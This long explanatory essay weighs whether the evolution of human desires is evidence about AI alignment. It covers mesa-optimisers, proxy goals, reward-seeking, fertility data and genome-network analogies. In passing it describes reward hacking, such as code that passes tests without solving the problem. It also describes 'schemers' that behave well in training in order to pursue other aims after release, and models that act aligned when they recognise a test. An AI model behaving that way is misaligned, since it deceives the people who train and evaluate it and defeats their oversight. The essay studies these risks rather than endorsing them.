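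Among the fig-eaters, even a small drop in offspring can matter a lot. Suppose that judging nutrition takes a larger brain, and that feeding this brain lowers an animal's offspring from 2 to 1.9. In the world without ice cream, sweetness-seekers will then outnumber nutrition-seekers by 13 to 1 after 50 generations, starting from equal numbers. They would still spread if occasionally eating a sweet but poisonous berry lowered their own offspring to 1.95. Selection can therefore favour seeking a slightly unreliable proxy over seeking the thing it stands for, if the proxy takes less energy to judge.

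Learning to pursue fitness from experience would have been no easier, because a lifetime provides so little feedback about it. *Origins of domain specificity* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1994) illustrates this with a woman deciding how much to help her brother. Suppose that if she helped, she would have one fewer child and he would have an average of 1.5 more. By Hamilton's rule, helping would lower her inclusive fitness, because half of 1.5 is less than 1. She could not learn this from anything she observed. Her family would also be poor teachers, because her brother and mother would both do best to urge her to help. His inclusive fitness rises if he gains more than half of what she loses, and their mother's rises if he gains more than she loses.

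The effects of natural selection accumulate over a vast number of lives, so selection could favour people who were wary of snakes even if they had never seen anyone die of a bite. Cosmides and Tooby add that no single sign of success works in every part of life. For instance, avoiding sex with relatives raises fitness, but refusing to help them often lowers it.

Evolutionary psychologists conclude that the mind must contain many specialised mechanisms, and that general-purpose ones alone could not have guided our ancestors. *The Evolution of the Human Mind* objects that they fail to take general intelligence seriously, and finds it implausible that human intellectual life is just a large collection of narrow skills. Even if the objection is right, general intelligence could help people find better ways to get what they want without giving them a single goal.

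### Mesa-optimisation

Hubinger and colleagues describe the same situation in terms that cover both brains and AI. A base optimiser is a process that searches through possible systems for ones that score well on some criterion, called the base objective. They count both gradient descent and natural selection as base optimisers. Sometimes the system found this way searches too, considering possible plans and picking those that score well on an internal criterion. They call such a system a mesa-optimiser and its criterion the mesa-objective. In AI training, the base objective is the training objective, and the mesa-objective is the learned goal of a system that plans. A person deciding what to cook for supper is a mesa-optimiser by this definition, but a plant is not, because it follows fixed rules.

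If we assume that a mesa-optimiser plans perfectly, we can write the relationship between the two objectives as

θ* = arg max_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here π_θ is the behaviour of a system with parameters θ, E is an average over the training situations, and "arg max" is the choice that makes the quantity after it as large as possible. In the first formula, training picks the parameters whose behaviour scores best on the base objective. In the second, the system behaves in whatever way best serves its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective doesn't appear in the first formula, so it can affect the outcome of training only through the system's behaviour.

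Training might produce a planner because the system has to deal with many different situations. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. They measure the work of a search in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. Training has P bits to spend. It uses f(x) of them to build a planner that can do x bits of searching whenever it acts, and divides the rest equally among N situations that each need a different response. The total for each situation is

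(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 and, for illustration, f(x) is x². With two situations, ready-made responses provide 5,000 bits per situation, and the best planner adds half a bit. With 200 situations, ready-made responses provide 50 bits per situation, while a planner with x = 100 provides 100. The more varied the tasks, the more worthwhile it is to build a system that makes its own plans. This may be why animals with brains cope with new situations better than plants do.

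A mesa-optimiser is proxy-aligned if its mesa-objective is a proxy that correlated with the base objective in training. Hubinger and colleagues give two cleaning robots as examples. One wants to sweep dusty floors as often as possible, and cleans them as a side effect. Given the chance, it would scatter the dust again to keep sweeping. The other wants dust in its vacuum cleaner, and cleans floors to get it. It would vacuum up the soil in a potted plant instead if that were easier. Our taste for sugar resembles the first robot's goal, because eating sweet food used to provide nutrition as a side effect.

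A robot can also behave well because it is mistaken. Another of their robots wants as little stuff as possible to exist, and wrongly believes that the dirt it picks up is destroyed. It will clean diligently until it learns that the dirt still exists, and then its behaviour will get worse even though its goal hasn't changed.

Training may fail to produce the right goal even when the data show clearly what earns the reward. Suppose a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and the system gets its reward when the lamp lights up. The delay shows that the reward depends on the lamp and not on the button. But a system that wants to press the button and one that wants the lamp on will both press the button as often as they can, so they get the same reward. Hubinger and colleagues do not estimate how often training produces a system that pursues such a proxy, and say that nobody has a complete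 theory of this. They suspect that a system trained by small steps would first become good at pursuing proxies and might come to pursue the base objective itself later, because that requires also understanding how the two are related.

### Whether a trained AI wants reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Alex Turner, 2022) argues that training an AI with rewards does not generally make it want rewards, because a reward only strengthens whatever led to it. Turner's example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which makes the thoughts and decisions that led to the meal more likely in future. Those were mostly thoughts about friends, the nearby restaurant and the pizza. Thoughts about reward become stronger only if the person was already having them.

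He then imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens the robot's ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it could press the button itself. But pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to pick up rubbish, so a robot that cares about rubbish has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

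Mathematical proofs show that certain learning methods end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that the proofs rely on assumptions that fail in practice, such as that the learner tries every action at least once. A person who learned this way would have to try cocaine, and a robot would soon destroy itself.

Turner also considers the argument that because training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, it will produce systems that want reward. His counterexample is evolution, which selected for inclusive fitness but didn't produce creatures that aim at it. Yudkowsky uses the same premise, but Turner uses it against one of the reasons for fearing AI. He adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with it, like the redness of the doors in the maze example.

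Wanting reward is therefore different from wanting what the developers intended or wanting a proxy for that. Suppose developers want a robot to keep an office clean, and reward it whenever a camera shows no rubbish on the floor. The table shows what the robot would do if it wanted each of these three things.

| What the robot wants | If it can only use the bin | If hiding rubbish under a rug is easier | If it can change the reward number directly |
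|---|---|---|---|
| A clean office (the intended goal) | Uses the bin | Uses the bin | Leaves the number alone |
| A floor that looks clear (a proxy) | Uses the bin | Uses the rug | Leaves the number alone |
| A high reward | Uses the bin | Uses the rug | Changes the number |

In recent years, AI systems have often earned rewards in ways their developers didn't intend, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Some people took this "reward hacking" as proof that Turner was wrong. He replies in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that such behaviour is like hiding rubbish under the rug, whereas his claim was about systems that pursue the reward number itself. This is a fair defence of what he wrote, but reward hacking is still a problem for developers who want the task done properly.

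Turner has also narrowed his claim. He added a note limiting the original essay to policy gradient methods, one family of training methods, and in the later essay he withdraws an argument that assumed a system would acquire other goals before it learned what a reward was, much as people come to care about their friends before they learn about the brain's reward system. But language models have already read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doubts that ordinary training will produce it spontaneously.

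A reward can also contain a proxy before training begins. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. If the developers gave the robot extra reward for using soap, it might learn to value soap even where water would do.

Developers also do not necessarily need a system that wants exactly what its training rewards. A parent who gives a child sweets for telling the truth hopes the child will become honest, and would be disappointed if the child only wanted sweets. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two* (2023) summarises another essay by Turner, which criticises the plan of expressing what we want very precisely as a loss and then making an AI care only about that loss. He argues that every step is needlessly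 difficult or rests on an unnecessary assumption.

### Several goals that training could favour

If reward doesn't determine what a system wants, we need some other way to predict it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from the idea that a motive gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training strengthens. Three very different kinds of motive can do equally well by this standard:

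- The system may want reward, or something closely connected with being selected.
- It may have some unrelated long-term aim, such as making paperclips, and behave well in training so that it can pursue that aim after its release. The essay calls such a system a schemer.
- It may have a patchwork of narrower motives that together earn the full reward.

If the reward is flawed, pursuing the intended goal earns slightly less reward than pursuing these. A system that tries to write good code loses reward whenever a faulty test rejects a correct answer, while a reward-seeker gives the answer the test accepts.

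However, the essay argues that training doesn't necessarily produce the motive with the highest reward. Training stops long before behaviour is perfect, so the outcome also depends on where the system started. A language model begins reinforcement learning with habits from human writing, and its developers may have described the intended goal to it many times. This could make the intended goal more likely than its reward alone would suggest. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them, which is an important influence.

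### Whether knowing a goal helps a system acquire it

Our ancestors had no concept of fitness, whereas language models have a concept of human values and can explain what people generally care about and what their developers want from them. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that evolution seems to differ from machine learning in this respect, because an AI's input may contain the information it needs to understand its training objective. If a network already represents what its developers intend, training might only have to connect that representation to its behaviour, which natural selection could not do with fitness.

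The usual reply is that one can understand a goal without caring about it. Astral Codex Ten notes that its author knows why evolution gave him a sex drive, but that this knowledge doesn't replace his desire for sex with a desire to reproduce. Similarly, a con artist may understand his victims' hopes and use that understanding to rob them.

This reply shows that knowledge isn't enough to create a wish, but it doesn't show that knowledge makes no difference to training. People learned about genes only recently, long after their drives had evolved, so selection has had almost no time to act on anyone who understood genes. If our ancestors had understood heredity for the last hundred thousand years, people who cared about spreading their genes might have left more descendants, and the wish might now be common. We can't tell from the human case whether this would have happened. Language models,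 by contrast, learn about human values before they go through reinforcement learning.

The other causes of the gap also apply differently to AI. A system that already has a concept of its developers' intentions can use it with little extra effort, so simple proxies may have less of an advantage than they had for our ancestors. Feedback on a short answer arrives at once, although nobody can quickly judge a plan whose effects will take decades. But training still can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour. A language model has concepts of reward, test scores and human approval as well as of its developers' intentions, and training could connect its behaviour to any of them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of present models as increasingly like a wish to perform well in training and evaluations, so having a concept of the developers'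 intentions evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will adopt them as its goal.

To test how much the concept matters, researchers could train two language models in the same way, except for removing every discussion of some value, such as privacy, from one model's training text. They would then reward both models for behaviour that fits respect for privacy and some simpler proxy equally well, and test them in situations where the value and the proxy call for different actions. If the model trained on discussions of privacy respected it far more often, and this held for many values and proxies, the human case would be a poor guide to what training does with an available concept. If both models usually followed the proxy, the objection would be much weaker. Turner suggests a similar test of whether reward-seeking still appears in a model trained on text that never mentions AI.

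Such tests could mislead researchers if the model recognises them. As Hanada explains, a model with its own objective that understands it is in training may behave as if it were aligned, so that training doesn't change that objective. Researchers would therefore need to test the model in situations it can't tell apart from real use, or reliably identify its goals by examining the network.

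## How far humans have departed from what they were selected for

The strong version of the argument from evolution depends on the claim that humans have departed drastically from gene proliferation. Hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible. But most people want children, and there are more than eight billion of us, so writers on AI disagree about whether humans are a failure or a great success at proliferating genes.

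### Cheap routes to more descendants

Soares argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) that people regularly give up fitness for other things. He imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that does the same work, such as leading you to settle in safe places with plenty of food, but calculates further ahead than your instincts can. He expects you to refuse, even if the change left you just as attractive to partners. You would presumably also refuse to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible, though someone who cared only about their genes would gladly accept.

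People also pass up chances to spread their genes. *A lot of people want kids*, a page in the online resources for Soares and Yudkowsky's book, notes that sperm banks pay their donors, whereas people who wanted to spread their genes would pay the banks. People compete much harder for promotions and places at famous universities than for chances to donate. Most tyrants didn't try to use their power to have thousands of children.

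People could have far more children than they do. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a sperm donor to stop donating after he had fathered at least 550 children. If an ordinary man could father a tenth as many, a father of two has fewer than 4% of the children he could have had. Ben Pace, commenting on Soares's essay, thinks that many women could have 50 to 100 children by having surrogates carry pregnancies from their eggs, and that a few could have tens of thousands. Thomas Kwa adds that a woman could persuade her male relatives to donate sperm. A brother's child counts half as much towards her inclusive fitness as her own, so 20 extra children he fathered because of her would count as much as ten of her own.

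Not everyone could do this at once, because donors would compete for the same recipients. The numbers show how many more children an individual could have, but they are a poor guide to how fast the whole species could grow.

Shoshannah Tekofsky disagreed with Soares in an essay now titled *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*. She knows people, most of them women, who make all their major decisions with the quality and quantity of their offspring in mind. For example, waiting for a better partner uses up fertile years but may produce children who do better. She also thought that a rich woman who hired surrogates on a large scale would face a backlash that could harm her children for decades. Tekofsky deprecated the essay after concluding that she and Soares meant different things by "optimiser". She had counted people as optimisers if they did the best they could bring themselves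 to do, even if fear or habit ruled out the best option.

### Birth limitation before modern contraception

In Yudkowsky's account, contraception was part of a late burst of technology that broke the link between human desires and fitness. Sotala thinks this overstates contraception's role, because people have always had ways to limit their families. He draws on *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey of how different societies treat children. The Ache, foragers in the forests of Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Ayoreo women often had several brief affairs before settling with one man, and commonly buried the babies born from those affairs.

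Sotala also points out that a baby needs years of care, so parents who wanted only sex would have left few surviving children. He thinks evolution gave people separate desires for sex, for having children and for protecting them, and that people still have all three. In a 2022 survey he cites, only 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any.

How many children people want has long depended on how they live. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp and feed them well into their teens, so they prefer fewer. Farmers can put children to work early, and have more. Sotala suggests that we inherited a way of weighing children against other things, which leads people to want more or fewer children depending on their conditions. Hanson has proposed that wealth is returning people to forager-like attitudes. If so, modern families are small because this inherited mechanism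 still works as it always did.

But limiting births can raise fitness. Suppose a forager has a toddler and a newborn. If she tries to carry and feed both, each has a 40% chance of growing up, for an average of 0.8 survivors. If she gives up the newborn, the toddler's chance rises to 90%, for an average of 0.9. Birth spacing can work in the same way. According to *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, !Kung mothers in the Kalahari carry their children for longer where predators are common, which delays the next pregnancy. *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, a study of three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, found evidence of a trade-off between the number of children a woman bore and how well they did.

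Ancient infanticide is therefore poor evidence that our ancestors neglected fitness, and using contraception doesn't prove that couples neglect it today. We need to know whether having fewer children still leads to more descendants in later generations.

### Fewer children, richer descendants

Rob Bensinger, another commenter on Soares's essay, suggested a test. If poor families have more descendants than rich ones, a parent maximising fitness should be seriously tempted to raise many poor children with few options, but most parents would find the idea appalling.

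Sweden has good data on what such a parent would gain. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) followed 13,672 babies born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, along with their registered descendants, up to 2009. The babies' parents had 3.2 children on average, and the babies grew up to have 1.7. The average was 2.3 among those who had any children, which is the fairer comparison because all the parents had at least one.

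The researchers wanted to test two explanations of small modern families. The first is that a small family eventually produces more descendants because its children are richer. The second, proposed by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, is that people evolved to strive for wealth and status because those who had them used to have more surviving children. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on making a child competitive, even though nearly every child now survives.

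Children from small families did do better. After adjusting for the parents' social position and other differences, children from families with one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more. They were also much more likely to go to university, and had somewhat higher incomes. The benefits were greatest in families that were already well off, and many lasted into later generations, though they weakened.

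To measure long-term fitness, Goodman and her colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, then multiplied that number by the descendant's relatedness to the original baby. A grandchild expected to have 1.6 more children would add 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.4. By this measure, people who had more children had much higher fitness. Coming from a small family did not make descendants more likely to survive or marry, or give them more children of their own. Bolund (2017) describes the same result as high fertility doing no harm to the reproductive success of grandchildren or great-grandchildren.

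A Swede who wanted to maximise fitness should therefore have had the seventh child, despite the lower marks. The study is observational and covers one rich country with a generous welfare state, but it is strong evidence against the idea that parents there increased their fitness by trading quantity for quality. It fits better with Kaplan's explanation that status was a proxy that stopped working when conditions changed, which is an example of the argument from evolution.

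### Falling birth rates

The same thing may be happening on a much larger scale. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the global fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. According to the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?*, the rate was over five in the 1960s, and more than two thirds of humanity now live in countries below the replacement rate, the number of births per woman needed to keep a population constant. Africa is the only region still above it, at 4.0, according to UN figures reported by the Pew Research Center.

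The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded in August 2026 that global fertility has probably fallen below replacement for the first time in history. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), reports that most of the decline has come from poor and middle-income countries, and from women with less money and schooling. Small families are therefore no longer confined to the rich. According to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026), the economists put global replacement at about 2.20 births per woman, above the usual 2.1, because more children die young in poor countries. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

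Sotala has said that birth rates have been falling for a fairly short time and may not go on falling. However, Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found that where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has become low, it has so far not risen again. Policies to encourage births can change the birth rate in a particular year without much effect on lifetime totals.

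If fertility settled at 1.6 births per woman and the replacement rate were 2.1, each generation would be 76% as large as the one before. A population of 9 billion would shrink to about 600 million after ten generations, or roughly 300 years, which would still be far larger than the population of any other great ape.

### Selection in modern populations

Natural selection hasn't stopped, and it might reverse the decline. Tekofsky argues that contraception creates a new selection pressure. Lust used to be enough to make people parents, whether or not they planned to be, but now people who want children leave more descendants. After some generations, most people alive might have inherited a strong wish for children.

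How soon this could happen depends on how reliably children inherit the wish for a large family. Suppose 10% of women have this wish and raise three children each, while the rest raise 1.5. If every child takes after its mother, the first group makes up 18% of the next generation and 64% after four generations, or a little over a century. If instead only half of the children in large families keep the wish, and nobody else acquires it, each of these mothers passes it on to 1.5 children and her other 1.5 join the majority. The group's share then falls to 9% in one generation. Culture can easily reduce how many children keep the wish, for example when people raised in large religious families leave the religion.

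Researchers can also measure what selection currently favours. Goodman and colleagues note that studies of traditional and modern populations consistently find selection for having a first child earlier. One study of American women found selection for shorter height, lower cholesterol and lower blood pressure. These studies usually count only a person's children, and the Swedish results suggest this is a reasonable guide to long-term fitness.

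In 2017 the geneticist Augustine Kong and his colleagues used DNA from 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990 to give each person a score that adds up the small effects of many alleles associated with longer schooling. People with higher scores tended to have fewer children and to have them later. The average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, a fall of one standard deviation would take a thousand years. The score reflects who stayed in school in particular societies, and is not a measure of ability.

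Results for behaviour can even show the opposite. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compared brothers who had taken the army's intelligence test. On average, men in the lowest group had 0.58 fewer children than those with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest group had 0.14 more.

None of these results shows selection for wanting descendants as such. An allele that leads people to have children earlier will spread whether it works through a love of babies, impatience or a dislike of school. Modern selection may well make people more fertile in the same way past selection did, by giving them another set of drives.

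### Success by numbers

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, reaches the opposite conclusion to Soares. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he measures success by how many copies of human genes exist, and calculates that humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical species of great ape. With eight billion humans and perhaps 300,000 chimpanzees, the ratio is about 27,000. He accuses Soares of the "naive engineer fallacy", meaning that Soares criticises one detail of evolution's design and ignores how well the whole design performs. He thinks a brain that consciously calculated its fitness would have been a poor design, and that it doesn't matter that many individuals leave no descendants, because that is normal in most species.

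Cannell also considers what a real failure would look like. If intelligence tended to make animals lose interest in reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations that died out because their builders stopped having children. We have found none, but this is weak evidence, because human-level intelligence may be so rare that there were no earlier cases to find. Cannell grants that observers could not exist in a lineage that had already died out, so our own survival is weaker evidence than it seems.

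His main opponent, who posts as TekhneMakre, replied that selection promotes alleles that increase their share of the population, even if the population shrinks as a result. TekhneMakre and Cannell continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), where TekhneMakre made what I think is the better objection. Humans developed technology for their own reasons, and the power it gave them also increased their numbers. A species that wanted something quite different might have become just as numerous while pursuing it. To find out what people want, we should look at what they do once they have the power to choose, and many then choose small families.

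Soares and Yudkowsky expect humans to depart further from what they were selected for. In their online resources, they imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecules that prevent every disease. They think most parents would eventually accept it. Whether this would be a departure depends on whether the new molecules still carried the parents' traits to later generations, because selection depends on heredity, not on DNA specifically. Turner made a related complaint in a comment on Soares's essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, saying that it left fitness under-defined.

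Cannell dismisses arguments of this sort as circular because they use a prediction that humans will abandon their genes as evidence that evolution failed. TekhneMakre answers that we already have evidence in what people want and say they intend. I agree with Cannell that the predicted decline hasn't been observed. But a forecast based on people's present motives isn't circular, and past population growth doesn't refute it.

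The AI researcher Katja Grace defends humanity's record on different grounds. She accepts that humans have far fewer children than they could, but thinks natural selection in its broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist and keep existing, including genes, ideas, tools and rocks. By that standard, she thinks humans may do extremely well, because they have a fair chance of spreading to other stars. She finds this surprising because human drives were shaped by conditions hundreds of thousands of years ago, and she admits that humans may also destroy themselves.

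Survival is useful for almost any goal, so the possibility that humans will last a long time is little evidence about whether they kept the goals that selection favoured. A species devoted to music would also want to survive and control more resources. Grace's argument gives some reason to expect that advanced AI systems will be good at surviving, but people hope for something more specific from them than survival.

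### How the verdict depends on the measure

These writers mostly agree about the facts and apply different tests.

| Measure | Evidence | Departure from gene proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| What individuals want | Few people try to maximise their descendants, though most want children | Almost complete for fitness itself, much smaller for raising children |
| Number of people | More than eight billion, with growth slowing | None so far |
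| Share of attainable descendants | About 2.25 births per woman, when many couples could raise six children or more | Large, and greater with each generation |

The third measure is the hardest to calculate, because it requires an estimate of what was possible. If every couple raised six children, the population would triple each generation and be 243 times as large after five. At 2.25 births per woman, with replacement at 2.2, it would be only 1.12 times as large, which is less than 1% of the size it would reach with six children per couple. But 243 times the present population is about two trillion people, and nobody knows how to feed that many. If the possible maximum is lower, humans have fallen less far short of it.

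Cannell doesn't think a score of 1% would be a failure. When a commenter guessed that humans would eventually reach about 1% of what evolution could have got from them, Cannell compared it to wealth. If the most anyone could own is $100 trillion, a person with $100 billion has only 0.1% of the maximum, but we would hardly say they had failed to get rich.

The first and third measures therefore support the strong version of the argument from evolution, but the second does not yet. There is little doubt that people are indifferent to fitness as such. The evidence for a drastic change in outcomes is recent and consists mainly of the gap between how many children people have and how many they could have.

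### An AI that cares about us as we care about fitness

If an AI cared about human welfare as much as people care about genetic fitness, it might value some things closely related to our welfare, as we value children, and ignore the rest.

The number of people corresponds to how much good the AI has done so far. An AI could do well by this measure for years while it still depended on people for electricity, computers and permission to operate, just as our ancestors' drives produced many children while there were few other ways to satisfy them. The share of attainable descendants corresponds to how much of what we want we would get from an AI that was free to do something else. Soares and Yudkowsky worry about that situation because they expect such an AI to find its own equivalents of birth control, which would satisfy its version of friendliness without giving people anything they would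 want.

Cannell sets a much lower standard, under which AI succeeds if it doesn't drive humanity extinct or cause something nearly as bad. An AI that spent 1% of a galaxy's resources on human welfare could easily meet it. But an AI that cared slightly about people might not set aside 1% for them. Most people care somewhat about wild animals and still build houses where the animals lived. If the AI needed the Earth's resources, its small preference for human welfare could lose every time to a stronger preference for something else.

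The number of AI systems also matters. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* asked Cannell to imagine a single superintelligent AI whose concern for human welfare was as strong as a randomly chosen person's wish to have as many descendants as possible. Cannell replied that this would be like one medieval person taking over the world by magic. He estimated a 50% to 90% chance that human genes would still do reasonably well, which leaves a 10% to 50% chance of disaster, and he did not count that as a success.

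He expects many AI systems to share power instead. If each cares a little about people and their other goals conflict, he argues, the other goals cancel out and their shared concern for people remains. A small model shows when this works. Suppose 100 AIs each control one unit of resources. Each AI values a unit spent on its own project at 1, a unit spent on another AI's project at 0, and a unit spent on human welfare at 0.02, whichever AI spends it. An AI acting alone will spend its unit on its own project and get 1. But if all 100 make a binding agreement to spend everything on human welfare, each gets 100 × 0.02 = 2, twice as much. With only ten AIs, the same agreement would give each 0.2, so they would refuse it.

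The result depends on the agreement being enforceable. An AI that broke it while the other 99 kept it would get 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, so each has a reason to cheat, like the defectors among cooperators. The result also depends on the AIs having different goals. If all 100 were copies of one model with the same project, devoting everything to it would be worth 100 to each, and people would get nothing. Companies run many copies of each model and train different models on much the same text, so large numbers of AIs may provide less protection than Cannell hopes.

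Human populations have another safeguard that a population of AIs might lack. Groups that have more children gradually replace groups that have fewer, so selection keeps pushing people back towards reproduction. A commenter on Cannell's essay observed that nothing similar automatically pushes engineered systems towards human ethics. Competition between AIs would favour the ones that gained the most customers, computers or money. AIs that served people would therefore have an advantage for as long as people controlled those resources.

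## Whether a genome corresponds to a trained network

Several critics of the argument from evolution think it compares the trained network with the wrong thing. A person's genes build a brain that can feel hunger, lust and affection, and the brain then learns for decades from parents, friends, schools and films. Natural selection shaped the genes, but it never edited what the person learned, such as a plan to stop at two children. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts an AI network directly, including whatever parts of it hold the network's knowledge and goals.

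### The genome as training code

Two nested loops produce a human mind. The outer loop is selection on genomes, which takes one step per generation. The inner loop is the learning a brain does over a lifetime, most of which starts afresh in every child. A girl born to Japanese parents but adopted in Norway grows up speaking Norwegian, because she inherited the ability to learn a language but no particular language.

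Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, proposed a different pairing in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as versatile as a person.) His example is an AI that learns to play Pac-Man.

| Human | Pac-Man system |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running the system |
| Learning over a lifetime | Training |
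| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained system |
| Evolution | The engineers who wrote the code |

In this table, the network's parameters correspond to the connections in an adult's brain, and gradient descent to childhood. The genome is only roughly comparable to code, since Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) warns that the genome is neither a blueprint nor an algorithm.

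A simple count supports Byrnes's pairing. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, an essay by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, notes that people have about 25,000 genes but around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells. The genome is about three billion letters long, and each letter is one of four, or two bits, so the genome holds at most about six billion bits. Storing just one bit per synapse would take 100 trillion bits, about 17,000 times more than that. The genome therefore can't list the synapses one by one, but it can contain rules for building them, just as a few lines of code can draw a chessboard with a million squares. The commenter guesses that describing the brain's built-in reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, and that describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

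The genome's capacity of six billion bits limits how much detail it can specify, but doesn't determine which details. That capacity would be more than enough to specify a wish to have descendants, if the genome had some way to attach that wish to the right thoughts.

### Whether genes can specify a value

Turner argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that the genome usually can't directly access concepts the brain learns. A genome can wire a circuit to the retina because signals from the eye enter the brain at a predictable place. It could therefore build a circuit that responds to cute faces and triggers a reward. But a child has to learn what death is, and the concept probably doesn't form in the same place or pattern in every brain. The genome therefore can't instill a fear of death by building a circuit in advance that fires whenever a person thinks about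 dying. For the same reason, it can't directly reward thoughts about family or punish thoughts about cheating on a partner. Developers who want an AI to value trees have a similar problem, because before training they don't know which parts of the network will come to represent trees.

Turner answers the suggestion that concepts might form in predictable places, at least relative to one another, by saying that people blind from birth use the regions of their brains very differently from sighted people. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in a blind person, and any concern for others that depended on the circuit would be missing too. He first put the chance that the genome has access to several such mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after talking to another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%.

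One commenter thought Turner had overlooked the older parts of the brain. Evolution had built circuits for controlling the body long before it produced the cortex, where most learned concepts form. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, so its concepts become connected to the older circuits without the genome having to locate those concepts. When you imagine a dangerous-looking man with a weapon, the old fear response starts. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the same process works for abstract concepts.

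Miller made a more basic objection in *The heritability of human values* (2022). He was criticising "shard theory", an account by Turner and the computer scientist Quintin Pope in which people's values develop through learning from a few crude built-in rewards. Miller replied that genetic variants build slightly different brains and the variants whose brains work better spread, so a genome never needs to scan a brain to find anything. He thought that Turner's argument, if sound, would also show that genes couldn't build a spine or a retina.

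Miller's evidence comes from behaviour genetics, which estimates heritability, the share of the variation between people that is due to genetic differences. A 2015 analysis combined 2,748 papers on twins, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family typically made a negligible difference. According to Miller, political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable too. He adds that the heritability of general intelligence rises between early childhood and adulthood, whereas shard theory seems to imply that genes should matter less as learning accumulates.

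These figures show that genes influence values, but they don't show how. A liking for basketball is probably heritable, partly because tall people tend to be good at it, but this doesn't require a gene that detects thoughts about basketball. Heritability also measures differences between people, so we can learn little from it about a desire that everyone shares. Turner accepts that evolution made people likely to be afraid when in danger of dying, and denies only that it did so with a circuit that detects the idea of death.

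I think both are right about their own question. Selection acts on what adults do after years of learning, so it can favour alleles that tend to produce a particular value, and the two-level structure doesn't shield learned values from it. But selection depends on a change in the genome that happens to produce the value in most of the children who inherit it, while gradient descent can change the parameters that are producing a bad answer now. So evolution's failure to make us want fitness is weaker evidence about what AI training will fail to do.

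### Two training runs or one

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope rejects a comparison often made in arguments from evolution, which treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. A brain keeps learning throughout life, both from rewards and from errors in its own predictions. A hunter 50,000 years ago and an office worker today have similar genomes, but their brains learned from different surroundings. Pope therefore regards them as two separate training runs and finds it unsurprising that they turned out differently.

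Suppose developers write code that rewards an AI whenever a sensor detects that it has touched something red. They first train an AI in mazes where only the doors are red, and it learns to go to doors. They then use the same code to train a new AI from scratch in mazes full of red balloons, and it learns to chase balloons. The second AI learned to seek what the sensor rewarded, and neither AI took a goal from one environment and misapplied it in another.

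Pope explains ice cream in the same way. Our genes build taste buds that set off a reward for sugar and fat. Someone who eats ice cream gets the reward and becomes keener to eat it again. Pope concludes that developers shouldn't reward an AI for doing bad things, though he grants that this can be difficult because they often use reward systems they don't fully understand.

Pope's description of how people come to like ice cream is better than the usual one. But the problem remains, because taste buds were a good guide to nutrition only in the ancestral environment. An AI company that kept an old reward while moving to new kinds of task could make the same mistake. Some human cases also fit Pope's description badly. Many women who took the contraceptive pill in the 1960s had grown up without it, so they met it as a new option when they were adults with settled wishes. However, they still acted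 in line with what their brains had learned to want, and departed only from fitness, which their brains had never received as a reward.

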